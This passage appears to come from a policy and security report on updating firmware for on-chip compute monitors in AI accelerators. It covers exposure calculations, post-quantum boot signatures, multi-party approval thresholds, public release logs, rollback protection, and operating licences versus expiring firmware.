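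Fixed firmware then has an exposure of 0.05 × 3.7 = 0.185, so the chip is vulnerable for an average of 68 days a year. Updatable firmware without abuse has an exposure of 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.066, or 24 days a year. The updatable firmware has four times as many flaws, but the manufacturer repairs each one 11 times faster.

The two designs are equally exposed when abusive updates make up the difference:

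*A* = (0.185 − 0.066) ÷ 3.7 ≈ 0.03 a year,

or one every 31 years. If abusive updates are rarer than that, updatable firmware is safer. If they are more common, fixed firmware is. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Changed assumption | Break-even rate of abusive updates per year | About one every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.032 | 31 years |
| Fixed firmware has 0.02 flaws a year | 0.002 | 460 years |
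| Fixed firmware has 0.2 flaws a year, as many as updatable firmware | 0.18 | 5.5 years |
| Updates repair flaws in 0.1 years (five weeks) | 0.045 | 22 years |
| Updates repair flaws in 1 year | None: fixed firmware is safer even without abuse | – |
| Replacing hardware takes 7.9 years, for flaws and abusive updates alike | 0.042 | 24 years |
| An abusive update takes 0.33 years to undo | 0.36 | 2.8 years |
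| A day under an abusive update does as much harm as ten days with a flaw | 0.003 | 310 years |

The faster an abusive update can be undone, the more such updates the manufacturer can tolerate, and designers have some control over that speed. If the boot ROM can always install a clean version, whatever the current firmware does, the manufacturer can tolerate about 11 times as many. The permanent part of the chip should therefore include a way to recover. The recovery key has to be separate from the ordinary update key, or a thief could use one stolen key for both updates and recovery.

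Slow repairs can cancel the advantage of updates. Estonia's last cardholders updated about 14 months after Infineon learned of its flaw. If repairs took that long, updatable firmware would be more exposed than fixed firmware under these assumptions, even if nobody abused the update channel.

The harm from an abusive update is the hardest input to estimate. A flaw usually helps only the owners who know about it and want to cheat, but a malicious update can reach every chip and might copy data from all of them or halt them together. Multiplying the harm by ten is a guess, but it cuts the tolerable rate to about one abusive update in 310 years. No company has run a firmware-signing service for nearly that long, so nobody can show from experience that one is safe enough.

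The calculation also counts exposure only from when the manufacturer learns of a flaw, although an attacker may have known about it for longer. Suppose attackers learn of every flaw *d* years before the manufacturer does. The exposures without abuse are then 0.05 × (3.7 + *d*) for fixed firmware and 0.2 × (0.33 + *d*) for updatable firmware, which are equal when *d* is about 0.8. If attackers typically have a head start of more than nine and a half months, fixed firmware is safer because it has fewer flaws. A state with a large team of researchers could plausibly have such a head start. This is also a reason to keep updatable code small, since fast repairs don't help against flaws the manufacturer hasn't found.

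Designers can use the same method for each layer. Suppose a piece of code would have the same number of flaws whether or not anyone could update it. With the repair times above, making it updatable is worthwhile only if abusive updates are less than about 0.91 times as common as flaws. For a tiny boot ROM with one flaw every 100 years, the threshold is one abusive update every 110 years. For monitoring logic with one flaw every five years, it is one every five and a half years. A well-protected signing process might meet the threshold for the monitoring logic, but it would be hard to be very confident that it met the one for the boot ROM. On these numbers, the boot ROM should be permanent and the monitoring logic updatable.

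### Signature checks that nobody can replace

Even code with no mistakes can become insecure if somebody finds a way to break the cryptography it uses. With a boot ROM, an attacker could then forge the manufacturer's signature and install any firmware. The news of late November and early December 2026 made this danger more pressing.

Most digital signatures today use RSA or elliptic curves. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break both, so the US standards agency NIST published replacements in August 2024, including two for signatures, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. ML-DSA relies on hard problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, as Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* explains. A related standard, ML-KEM, uses structured lattices to set up encryption keys.

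On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that an internal Claude model had discovered. The main one is a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. This means that the cost grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had believed. As a rough illustration, a cost of 2ⁿ squares whenever *n* doubles. A cost of *n* raised to the power log₂ *n* grows from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ when *n* doubles from 256 to 512. (The real algorithm has much larger exponents.)

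The result doesn't break ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), an independent panel of 21 cryptographers, calculated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the standard's weakest version. The new algorithm's advantage also appears as *n* grows, while ML-DSA keeps *n* fixed at 256 and gains strength by adding components. But CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, according to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG also notes separate recent attacks on structured lattices that need only ordinary computers, though these are only slightly faster than exponential. Anthropic called its result "a limited signal" that somebody might find weaknesses in structured lattices later, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

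NIST (2026) replied on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards, and urged organisations to adopt them faster. It also promised a quicker timetable for retiring the older algorithms but, according to Biometric Update, gave no new dates. The advice to adopt quickly is sensible for a web server, whose operator can install ML-DSA now and replace it later if necessary, but a designer who puts ML-DSA in a boot ROM is relying on it to stay secure for as long as the chip is in use.

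The older algorithms are riskier. On 2 December, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies didn't name the algorithms. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice work, but wouldn't say whether it involved quantum computers. He didn't expect criminals to be able to use it, and said it would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). That is much less reassuring for a compute monitor than for people with bank accounts, since the most capable attacker the monitor faces may be a state.

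The NSA (2026), the US agency responsible for protecting national security systems, singled out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust because they may be impossible to update after purchase. Buying the wrong ones could mean replacing the hardware later. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the NSA requires ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of the lattice standard, for signatures. But the 2022 version of the NSA's rules also allowed two hash-based methods, LMS and XMSS, for signing firmware.

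A hash-based signature is the safest choice for a boot ROM that can hold only one signature method. Whatever signature the chip uses, secure boot already depends on a hash function to fingerprint the firmware, so a hash-based signature adds no further mathematical assumption. Hash-based signatures are large, at 7,856 bytes for the smallest version of SLH-DSA compared with 96 for a common elliptic-curve signature. But this hardly matters for a firmware file of several megabytes. Signing is also slow, but a manufacturer signs only a few versions a year. LMS and XMSS are more compact, but the manufacturer must never reuse a one-time key, because reuse can allow forgeries.

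Blockchains have a similar problem, because changing their signatures requires agreement among many users. The Block reports that Justin Drake, a researcher at Ethereum, thought the lattice results vindicated Ethereum's and Bitcoin's plans to rely only on hashes.

CIRG also recommends combining methods based on different mathematics. Caliptra's second version does this by checking an elliptic-curve signature together with either ML-DSA or LMS. The boot ROM has to require both signatures, because if it accepted either one alone, an attacker would only need to break the weaker method. If each method had an independent 5% chance of failing during the chip's life, the chance that an attacker could forge both signatures would be 0.25%, while the chance that they could forge at least one would be 9.75%.

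If a boot ROM supports only one signature method and that method is broken, adding a new method to updatable firmware doesn't restore security. Suppose the ROM checks the second stage with RSA, and the manufacturer updates the second stage to check everything else with SLH-DSA. An attacker who can forge RSA signatures can still replace the second stage. For the change to work, the ROM needs both methods from the start and a fuse that makes it stop accepting RSA. The order to blow the fuse should carry an SLH-DSA signature, so that an attacker who has broken RSA can't use the order to disable the stronger method.

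The layers above the boot ROM can be more flexible. The NSA wants systems to have spare processing power and memory for future algorithms, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes this agility as the real measure of readiness. Estonia's government, for example, could abandon RSA on its identity cards only because the chips already supported an alternative. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* quotes similar advice from Whitehouse and from IBM's Vadim Lyubashevsky, also a member of CIRG.

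Chips already in data centres don't have all these options. Each Nvidia H100 has a permanent elliptic-curve identity key. Anyone who could break that type of cryptography could calculate the private key from the chip's public certificate and sign false reports in the chip's name. New firmware could add a quantum-resistant key, but the verifier would need a secure way to link it to the right chip. The old identity key could sign the new one, but that signature would be convincing only if it was made before anyone could forge it. Owners and verifiers therefore have a reason to register new keys early, while the old ones are still reliable.

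An executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until the end of 2031 to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant signatures. An accelerator bought in January 2027 would be nearly five years old by then, and might still be in use. For national security systems that can't be upgraded, the NSA recommends isolating them and monitoring their network traffic, according to iTnews. Isolation works poorly for a compute monitor, because a chip cut off from the network can't answer a landmark server or send a report. The verifier would have to rely on inspectors until the owner replaced the chip.

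## Deciding who may approve an update

A strong signature method stops anyone without the signing key from installing firmware, but whoever holds the key can sign any firmware. On most devices, only the manufacturer holds it. A monitor built this way is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's staff and procedures, and the government the manufacturer answers to.

### One manufacturer's key

A thief who copies the signing key can produce malicious firmware that every chip will accept. Manufacturers can make copying hard by keeping the key in a guarded device that signs files but never releases the key. However, an intruder on the company's network may still be able to send that device a malicious file to sign. Staff can do similar damage by accident, for example by signing a test version with its security checks switched off.

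A government could also order the company to write and sign an update against its will. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to create and sign software that would help unlock a gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone, so the courts never settled whether Apple had to comply. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* compares Nvidia's stance on remote controls with Apple's in that dispute.

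The usual precaution is to let very few people use the signing key. Google considered this inadequate for its phones because it gives anyone who wants a malicious update a short list of people to trick or threaten, which endangers those employees as well as users (Willden, 2018, *Insider attack resistance*).

### China's questions to Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market, and to provide supporting documents. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator noted that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown.

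Nvidia denied that its products had any backdoor for remote access or control. It then published a blog post in English and Chinese on 5 August, according to BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025). The post, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The post also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and Nvidia argues that the government's access also undermined users' confidence.

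A week after the denial, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had been discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work. Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so this is weak evidence that it believed the accusation.

Nvidia's denial is plausible, but it applies only to the chips as sold. The H20 belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100, and Petrie proposed adding a licence check to the H100 through new firmware. An update signed by Nvidia could therefore add a shutdown feature to a chip sold without one. The firmware comes with the driver, so the owner would have to install it. But without the source code, a Chinese data centre can't easily tell whether the next driver is safe, and refusing all new drivers would leave known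 flaws unpatched.

A foreign buyer also has to predict how Nvidia would respond to pressure from the US government. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilking*, the company's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, after he briefly resigned, and said senior US officials had advised that his return would not endanger national security. A buyer who already worries about government orders will not find this reassuring, though it is not evidence of a backdoor.

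### Asking the owner first

Google reduced its own power over users' phones by making the user approve certain updates. The Pixel 2 keeps its encryption keys in a tamper-resistant security module, whose firmware checks the user's password and limits how quickly anyone can guess it. Willden explains that nobody can replace this firmware without the correct password, even with a validly signed version. Google can force an update when it refurbishes a returned phone, but doing so erases the secrets that decrypt the previous user's data.

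*Insider Attack Resistance in the Android Ecosystem* (2019) outlines how this works on the Pixel 3, whose security chip has an active and an inactive storage slot:

1. The phone writes the new firmware into the inactive slot and marks it as untrusted.
2. The user enters the correct PIN, password or pattern.
3. The new firmware's slot becomes the active, trusted one.

GrapheneOS, a security-focused operating system based on Android, requires this protection in the phones it supports so that a stolen or surrendered signing key isn't enough to remove the limit on password guesses. Someone replying on its forum gave this reason to a user who asked what would happen if a government forced a developer to hand over the keys.

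Unlike a phone user, the owner of a compute monitor may have no reason to approve a genuine security fix. If version 11 lets the owner falsify reports, the owner can keep the flaw by never approving the fix in version 12. Requiring the owner's consent can protect against malicious updates, but repairs can't depend on that consent alone.

An owner's refusal to approve an update does the most harm if the monitor enforces a limit on training, because the owner can continue the forbidden training run. If the monitor only reports, its attestation will show the outdated version.

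Google's forced update suggests a compromise. The monitor could accept a properly signed patch without the owner's consent, but only after clearing the accelerator's memory and erasing the owner's keys. This would prevent the new firmware from reading a model that was on the chip before the update. The protection is weaker than on a Pixel, because the data centre's owner would probably load the same model again afterwards, and the rejected firmware could read it then.

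A seller can also make consent a condition of sale. In a 2025 post, Nvidia contrasted kill switches with software that operates "with the user's knowledge and consent". Its Fleet Intelligence service fitted that description until Nvidia decided to require some overseas cloud providers to use it. Those providers will still know what they are installing, but a company that depends on Nvidia's chips can't easily refuse.

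### Approval by several parties

If neither the manufacturer nor the owner should decide alone, the device can require signatures from several approvers. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for this, in which *n* parties may sign and any *k* signatures are enough:

1. The device calculates the hash of the firmware file.
2. It goes through the signatures that came with the file and skips any from a party that isn't on its list of approvers.
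3. It also skips any approver it has already counted, so that nobody can sign three times.
4. It checks each remaining signature against the hash, using that approver's public key.
5. It accepts the file once it has counted *k* valid signatures. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the file.

These steps check only who signed the file. If the version number, device type and expiry date are on a separate, unsigned label, an owner can edit them without invalidating any signature. Relabelling version 11 as version 13 would get it past rollback protection. Changing the device type could put a test version with no monitoring onto ordinary chips, and changing the expiry date from 2027 to 2057 would make a temporary version practically permanent.

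Approvers should therefore sign a hash that covers the label too:

signed hash = H(firmware, version, device type, expiry date, kind of update)

The device then has to compare each of these details with its own records. It should also copy the file into protected memory before checking it, so nobody can replace it between the check and the installation.

The pseudocode also gives approvers no way to withdraw a signature. If an approver signs in January and notices a flaw in February, the January signature stays valid, and anyone who later collects the other signatures can use it. Including an installation deadline in the signed hash would limit this problem.

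The extra signatures take up very little space, since three of the smallest SLH-DSA signatures come to about 24 kilobytes.

With five approvers and a threshold of three, an attacker needs three keys to forge an update, and three refusals (*n* − *k* + 1) block one. Suppose each key independently has a 5% chance of being compromised during the chips' working life. The chance that an attacker gets at least three is

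10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%,

or about 1 in 860. The terms cover the theft of exactly three, four and five keys. With a single key, the chance is 5%, or 1 in 20.

A higher threshold makes forgery less likely but makes it easier to block a repair. The last column below assumes that each approver also has an independent 5% chance of failing to sign a needed patch, whether because of a lost key or a political dispute:

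| Signatures required | Chance that an attacker can forge an update | Chance that a needed patch fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

For rival governments, 5% is probably too low a chance of refusal, which makes the last two rows look better than they should.

### Keys that fail together

The forgery figures depend on the keys being independent, which they might not be. All five approvers could keep their keys in the same model of security device. If that model generated weak keys, as Infineon's did, discovering the flaw would expose all five keys. A breakthrough against a signature method would also expose all five if every approver used that method. Three approvers based in one country could receive the same government order on the same day.

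Even a small shared risk outweighs the benefit of adding more keys. If there is a 1% chance of a failure that exposes all five keys, the chance of forgery rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, and nine-tenths of that comes from the shared failure. This is still below 5%, but a sixth or seventh approver would hardly reduce it. Having approvers use different security devices and signature methods would help more, as would making sure that no government has authority over *k* of them.

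An attacker can also insert malicious code into the firmware before the approvers receive it, without stealing any keys. All five might then sign it in good faith. To guard against this, each approver could compile the source code independently and check that the result matches the proposed file exactly. The manufacturer would have to share the source code, and the approvers would still have to read it carefully.

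The code that counts signatures is another shared weakness. Requiring five signatures instead of one would not have made AMD's flawed microcode check safer, because the attacker got around the check itself. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest giving each device two security processors, made by rival blocs, and locking the device if their outputs don't match. If each processor also checked approvals separately, a flaw in one bloc's version wouldn't be enough to install malicious firmware. The blocs would still need to protect the circuit that compares the outputs with an enclosure they both trusted, or with one enclosure inside another. Aarne and Petrie think buyers might tolerate an increase in overhead from, say, 5% to 10% for this.

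### Unanimity or a supermajority

Aarne and Petrie start from a system in which every approver has to sign an update. The approvers would probably be a few major states or blocs, and smaller states could act together as one approver. The manufacturer would put the approvers' public keys into each device during assembly. Nobody could then use an update against an approver without its agreement.

The drawback of requiring every approver's signature is that the one most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be. Adding approvers makes it more likely that one will have a very high tolerance for risk. It also slows negotiations, which is a serious problem when AI is changing quickly.

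The alternative is a vote, in which some members might have more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even large multinational companies might have enough leverage to demand one. But a coalition could then outvote a major state and, for example, slow down a type of chip or model that mainly that state uses. It might do so because of a political disagreement, or to make a leading AI developer share its technology. To be safe from this, a state needs *n* − *k* + 1 votes. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, but the other members would then still have the *k* votes they need.)

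A member's share of the votes can be a misleading measure of its influence over updates. Suppose two great powers have four votes each, a bloc of smaller states has two, and an update needs seven of the ten. Either power can block an update, because the other members have only six votes. But the two powers can approve one with their combined eight votes, so the smaller states' 20% share never affects the outcome. If the threshold rises to nine, approval must be unanimous, which gives the smaller states a veto too.

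Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, whatever the system is called. They also see an argument for letting a supermajority overrule a single state, because this could prevent one country from becoming too powerful. States might agree to this if they were unsure enough about which of them would be overruled.

Requiring unanimity also means that if one approver loses its key, nobody can ever update the devices again. The other four could be allowed to replace a lost key, but they could then expel the fifth by pretending that it had lost its key. A waiting period of several months would give the fifth time to object, but the devices' owners control the network connections and could block the objection from reaching the devices.

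### Security patches and rule changes

Patches are urgent, but a new rule can usually wait for negotiations, so Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring different numbers of signatures for different kinds of update. A change to the whole system might need a supermajority, and a change to a parameter within an agreed range only a smaller majority.

This works better for parameters than for patches. The device can check that a parameter file contains only numbers within the allowed range, but it can't reliably distinguish a patch from a rule change, because both are code. For instance, a "security patch" could make the monitor count only half of an accelerator's operations. A developer could then train with twice as much compute before reaching a reporting threshold, without any change to the threshold itself.

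One solution is to divide the firmware into compartments with different powers. Three of five signatures could be enough to patch the code that handles network messages, if that code can't read or alter the records of what the accelerator is doing. Patches to the code that interprets those records would need four or five. But that code is larger and changes more often, so many patches would still have to wait for the extra signatures.

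The strictest threshold should apply to changes to the list of approvers or to the thresholds. If three signatures were enough for such a change, three approvers could remove the other two and then approve anything they liked.

### Vetoes and collusion

A veto over repairs is more dangerous than a veto over new rules. Suppose a state finds a flaw that lets its own chips bypass a limit on training, and other states later find the flaw and write a patch. If every approver must sign the patch, the first state can block it and remain the only one not bound by the limit. Aarne and Petrie warn that other states might take drastic action to stop that state from gaining too much power. They think even the possibility of this situation could make enforced rules unacceptable to major states.

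With a threshold of three out of five, the state would need two allies to block the patch. This is a good reason to use a lower threshold for repairs than for rules, even though the two are hard to separate. But three colluding approvers could misuse the repair process, so its powers need to be narrow.

Aarne and Petrie also consider the view that vetoes are desirable because frontier AI could affect everyone and should perhaps go ahead only with the consent of all the major parties. They think a veto would be more practical if it applied only to chips used for research and development, while chips running finished models kept working under fixed rules. But the monitor would have to distinguish these uses, which is increasingly difficult now that reinforcement learning involves so much text generation.

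Operating licences can use the opposite arrangement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. With five states, all five would have to refuse before the chip stopped, so no state could shut down a rival's data centre alone. But any one of them could keep a smuggler's chips running, so the arrangement suits a treaty between rivals much better than export controls.

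### Secretly signed versions

Approvers can cheat by signing more than one version. Suppose they all publicly sign version 12, which adds a new restriction, while some of them secretly sign a competing version without it. Those signers could then run it in a hidden data centre, where the chips would have valid firmware and no evidence that version 12 existed.

The thresholds determine how many approvers have to cheat. If one version needs *j* signatures and the other needs *k*, the number who must sign both is at least

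*j* + *k* − *n*.

If each version of the firmware needs signatures from three of five approvers, two rival versions can both be approved if just one approver cheats by signing both. If each needs four signatures, at least three approvers have to cheat. But if one version needs three signatures and the other needs only two, two rival groups could each approve their own version without anyone signing twice. Aarne and Petrie are particularly concerned about a device that needs unanimous approval for new firmware but only one signature to extend the life of the old version, since a single approver could then keep the old rules in force.

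Requiring more signatures makes this kind of cheating harder, but it also makes the system easier to obstruct. Attestation can reveal which version a chip is running, but a state could hide some of its chips in a secret data centre and claim they were lost in transit.

Aarne and Petrie's third remedy is to control the devices that approvers use to sign. Each private key would stay inside a guarantee processor that gave every signature a serial number and would not sign conflicting versions. If an approver's public signatures were numbered 41 and 43, the other approvers would demand to see number 42. But they might not notice the gap until number 43 appeared, which could be months later.

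The serial numbers are convincing only if no copy of the key exists elsewhere. Petrie and Aarne point out that an approver can easily prove it signed an update by showing the signature. Proving it didn't sign one would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the key. A backup in a safe therefore has to be another signing device, with its own serial numbers and inspections. Petrie and Aarne leave the details to future research.

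### A public log of every release

A public log of firmware updates could expose secret versions sooner. *Insider Attack Resistance in the Android Ecosystem* includes transparency for system updates as well as protections for firmware, and web browsers already use public logs to catch fraudulent website certificates. A compute monitor would install an update only if it came with proof that its hash was in the log.

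The proof that a release is in the log can be very short. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains, then signs and publishes it. The sender supplies the other hashes that the device needs to recalculate that value from the release. For a log of 1,000 releases, this takes ten hashes, or 320 bytes. The proof arrives with the update, so the device doesn't need an internet connection.

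Requiring a public log and several approvers makes it much harder to use a stolen key or a secret government order against a single data centre. Firmware made for that one data centre would have to appear in the log, where anyone could see it, and the other approvers would ask what it was for. The log would also reveal two competing versions of the firmware, even if the hidden chips never sent an attestation.

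The log wouldn't prevent a malicious release. A hash doesn't show what the firmware does, so somebody still has to obtain the code and examine it. The log's operator could also show one version of the log to the public and another to the targeted chips. The devices could guard against this by requiring several independent organisations to sign the log's final value, but those organisations might collude, as the approvers might.

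Publishing a security patch can also help attackers, who may compare it with the old version to find the flaw. The approvers could log the patch's hash immediately and release the source code a few weeks later, once most owners had installed the patch. But outside experts could not then inspect the patch before it took effect.

### Limits on future rules

Owners may worry less about who approves updates if there are some things no update can do. Petrie and Aarne note that guaranteeing such limits requires a part of the monitor's logic that nobody can change. Otherwise, the approvers could remove a limit in one update and do what it had prohibited in the next.

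Some limits are easy to define, such as a range for a numerical threshold, but the most valuable ones are much harder. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ban on rules that favour or disadvantage particular states. A device could require the same firmware for every country, but that firmware could still slow down a kind of model that only one country develops. Aarne and Petrie don't know of a precise test that would reliably catch this.

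A simpler limit is a ratchet, which lets the rules become more permissive but never stricter. Voluntary updates have nearly the same effect, since owners will install new rules only if they benefit. Either approach protects owners from abusive rules, but it also prevents the approvers from tightening the rules in response to new evidence of danger. The initial rules would therefore have to be strict enough for unconfirmed risks, and owners would probably resist that more than the possibility of later restrictions.

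Another option is to guarantee owners a minimum level of use. When its current firmware expires, the device would fall back to a fixed, more restrictive baseline ruleset, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. The baseline might allow any computation on a small cluster with limited network bandwidth, since malicious groups could probably assemble a cluster of that size from consumer chips anyway. It could also permanently allow workloads that the approvers had once accepted, such as running a model they considered safe, but they couldn't withdraw that permission if they later found that the model was dangerous.

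A baseline would make majority voting more acceptable, because an outvoted state could reject the new rules and still use its chips for ordinary work. Major states would probably still object to losing the ability to do frontier research. It is also hard to decide how much the baseline should allow. Allowing too much leaves the approvers with little control over AI development, and allowing too little hardly protects anyone. Petrie and Aarne also point out that if the baseline has a security flaw, the approvers can't patch it without the users' cooperation, and users exploiting the flaw have no reason to cooperate.

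## Getting updates installed and preventing a return to old versions

An approved patch doesn't protect a chip until it is installed. If the approvers sign version 12 to fix a flaw in version 11, a chip still running version 11 keeps working with the flaw, and its owner may prefer not to update it.

The simplest policy is to publish signed updates and let owners install them when they choose. Petrie and Aarne consider this enough for verification, because an attestation will show that a chip is running an old version. It isn't enough for enforcement, because an owner who wants to exceed a training limit can keep the old version.

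Without changing the chip, sellers and governments can press owners to install updates. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty, or of easier export approval for later purchases. Nvidia has used similar leverage to spread its tracking software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, before Nvidia announced its wider requirement, it reportedly told cloud companies in the region that they had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official partners. Partners get preferred access to its chips.

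The threat of losing a warranty or partner status works on companies that expect to buy more chips, but a smuggler's customer has neither. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said on 30 November that it had shipped the servers reportedly found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. An update can be forced on servers like those only if their chips won't work without it.

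### Rollback protection

Version 11 still has a valid signature, so an owner who installs version 12 could go back the next day. Rollback protection prevents this with a second check:

1. The manufacturer includes a security version number in the signed part of each firmware file.
2. The chip stores a minimum number in fuses or other memory that can go up but never down.
3. At start-up, the chip checks the file's signature and then compares its number with the minimum. If the number is too low, the chip refuses to run the file.
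4. Once the new version is working, the chip raises the minimum to match it.

The fourth step matters even for chips that never ran the flawed version. Petrie points out that a chip will accept any signed release at or above its stored minimum. If a chip is running version 10, its owner can wait until the flaw in version 11 becomes public, then install version 11 to exploit the flaw. Taking version 11 off the manufacturer's website doesn't help, because other people have copies. The flaw remains exploitable until every chip's minimum is at least 12.

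Under Intel's instructions for its Gaudi accelerators, the operator installs the latest firmware, then runs a separate command that makes the chip revoke each older security version in turn. Intel warns that this can't be undone. On the Gaudi 2, the fuses that record these revocations normally have no power. The operator has to turn the power on through the server's management controller, so an intruder who controls only the main server can't burn the fuses. The operator then has to turn it off again to avoid burning any by accident.

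These precautions suit an operator who wants to protect its own machines. The owner of a compute monitor might install version 12 to satisfy a regulator but never run the second command. (The sample status report in Intel's instructions gives the minimum as 0, meaning the chip hasn't revoked anything.) A monitor should therefore raise the minimum without the owner's help. Petrie also wants the attestation to include the minimum, so the verifier can check it.

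Rollback protection can also prevent owners from undoing a faulty update by reinstalling the old version. For example, version 12 might fix a flaw in version 11 but crash during long training runs. The owner can go back to version 11 while the manufacturer prepares version 13, but only if the minimum allowed version is still 11. Once it has been raised to 12, the owner has to put up with the crashes or stop work. The manufacturer could sign version 11's code again as version 13, but this would bring back the flaw.

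Raising the minimum only after a trial therefore makes sense. When an operator first turns on secure boot on Intel's Gaudi, the chip similarly restarts in the new mode and burns the fuse only if it starts successfully. A check like this catches an update that won't start, but not one that fails on the tenth day of a training run. A two-week trial would catch more faults, but owners could return to version 11 at any time during it.

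### Licences that require a minimum version

Petrie and colleagues explain that a regulator can't rely on sending every chip an order to update or shut down, because the owner controls what reaches the device and can block the order. With an operating licence, the chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission, so an owner who blocks messages shuts down their own chips.

Petrie and Aarne describe how a licence could also force an update:

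1. The licensing authority signs a licence for a particular chip. It gives a period of use and the oldest firmware version the chip may run.
2. The owner delivers the licence to the chip.
3. The guarantee processor checks the signature and compares the required version with its own.
4. If its version is too old, or its last licence has run out, it blocks the accelerator.

A device number in the licence stops an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and a serial number stops the same chip from using it twice. Throttling a single capability, such as memory transfers, is a milder penalty than a shutdown, and O'Gara and colleagues mention it as an option. They also note that Intel already sells licences that unlock extra features on some of its chips. But a customer who defeats that system gains only a feature, so it is weak evidence of how well licensing would withstand a state.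 Ansari places enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms.

If a flaw in version 11 lets the owner skip the licence check, a licence that requires version 12 can't force the update. This is a good reason to keep the licence check in a small, separate part of the monitor. The security blocks that Petrie would scatter through the chip do this with fixed circuits, but they can't detect which firmware the chip is running. An authority could still use them to compel updates by refusing a new licence until the chip attests that it is running version 12. This works only if version 11 can't fake the attestation.

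### Firmware that expires

The other way to compel updates is to put an expiry date in the firmware. In the scheme Aarne and Petrie describe, each version has a limited lifetime, such as three months, which a clock in the device tracks. If the owner hasn't installed a newer version by then, the device locks down. The first versions might last only a month, because they will probably need frequent fixes. Later ones could last longer, unless AI changes so quickly that the rules need frequent revision.

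Expiring firmware takes much less administration than licensing. Four releases a year serve every chip, and no authority has to decide whether a particular owner may keep using its chips. That will appeal to foreign buyers, since a licensing authority could single out one company or country. But the power to single out owners also helps against smuggling, because the authority can refuse licences for chips it knows are stolen.

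Expiring firmware also gives every chip the same deadline, whereas licence renewals can be spread over the year. If the approvers are a day late with a firmware release, all 100,000 chips could stop at once.

### How long a licence should last

A chip with 90-day licences needs about four a year, so 100,000 chips need

100,000 × 365 ÷ 90 ≈ 406,000

licences a year. An owner who renews just before version 12 comes out can ignore it for up to 90 days. If licences last seven days, the longest delay is a week, but the authority has to issue

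100,000 × 365 ÷ 7 ≈ 5.2 million

a year. That is about one every six seconds, which a single computer could sign. O'Gara and colleagues list checking licences across hundreds of thousands of chips as an open question. The cryptography looks like the easy part of it, since each chip checks its own licence. Deciding who qualifies and getting the files to the chips on time will probably take more work.

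The right length depends on what an owner could do before the licence runs out. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ training operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, 100,000 H100s could perform

100,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

If the rules limit training runs to 10²⁶ operations, the owner could complete three forbidden runs of that size before having to install the patch. In seven days, the same chips could complete only about a quarter of a run. An owner with a million chips would need less than three days for a full run, so even weekly licences wouldn't stop the largest companies.

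| For 100,000 chips | 90-day licences | 7-day licences |
|---|---|---|
| Licences a year | 406,000 | 5.2 million |
| Longest an owner can ignore a patch | 90 days | 7 days |
| Training operations possible in that time | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips due for renewal each day | 1,100 | 14,300 |
| Licences per chip in five years | 21 | 261 |

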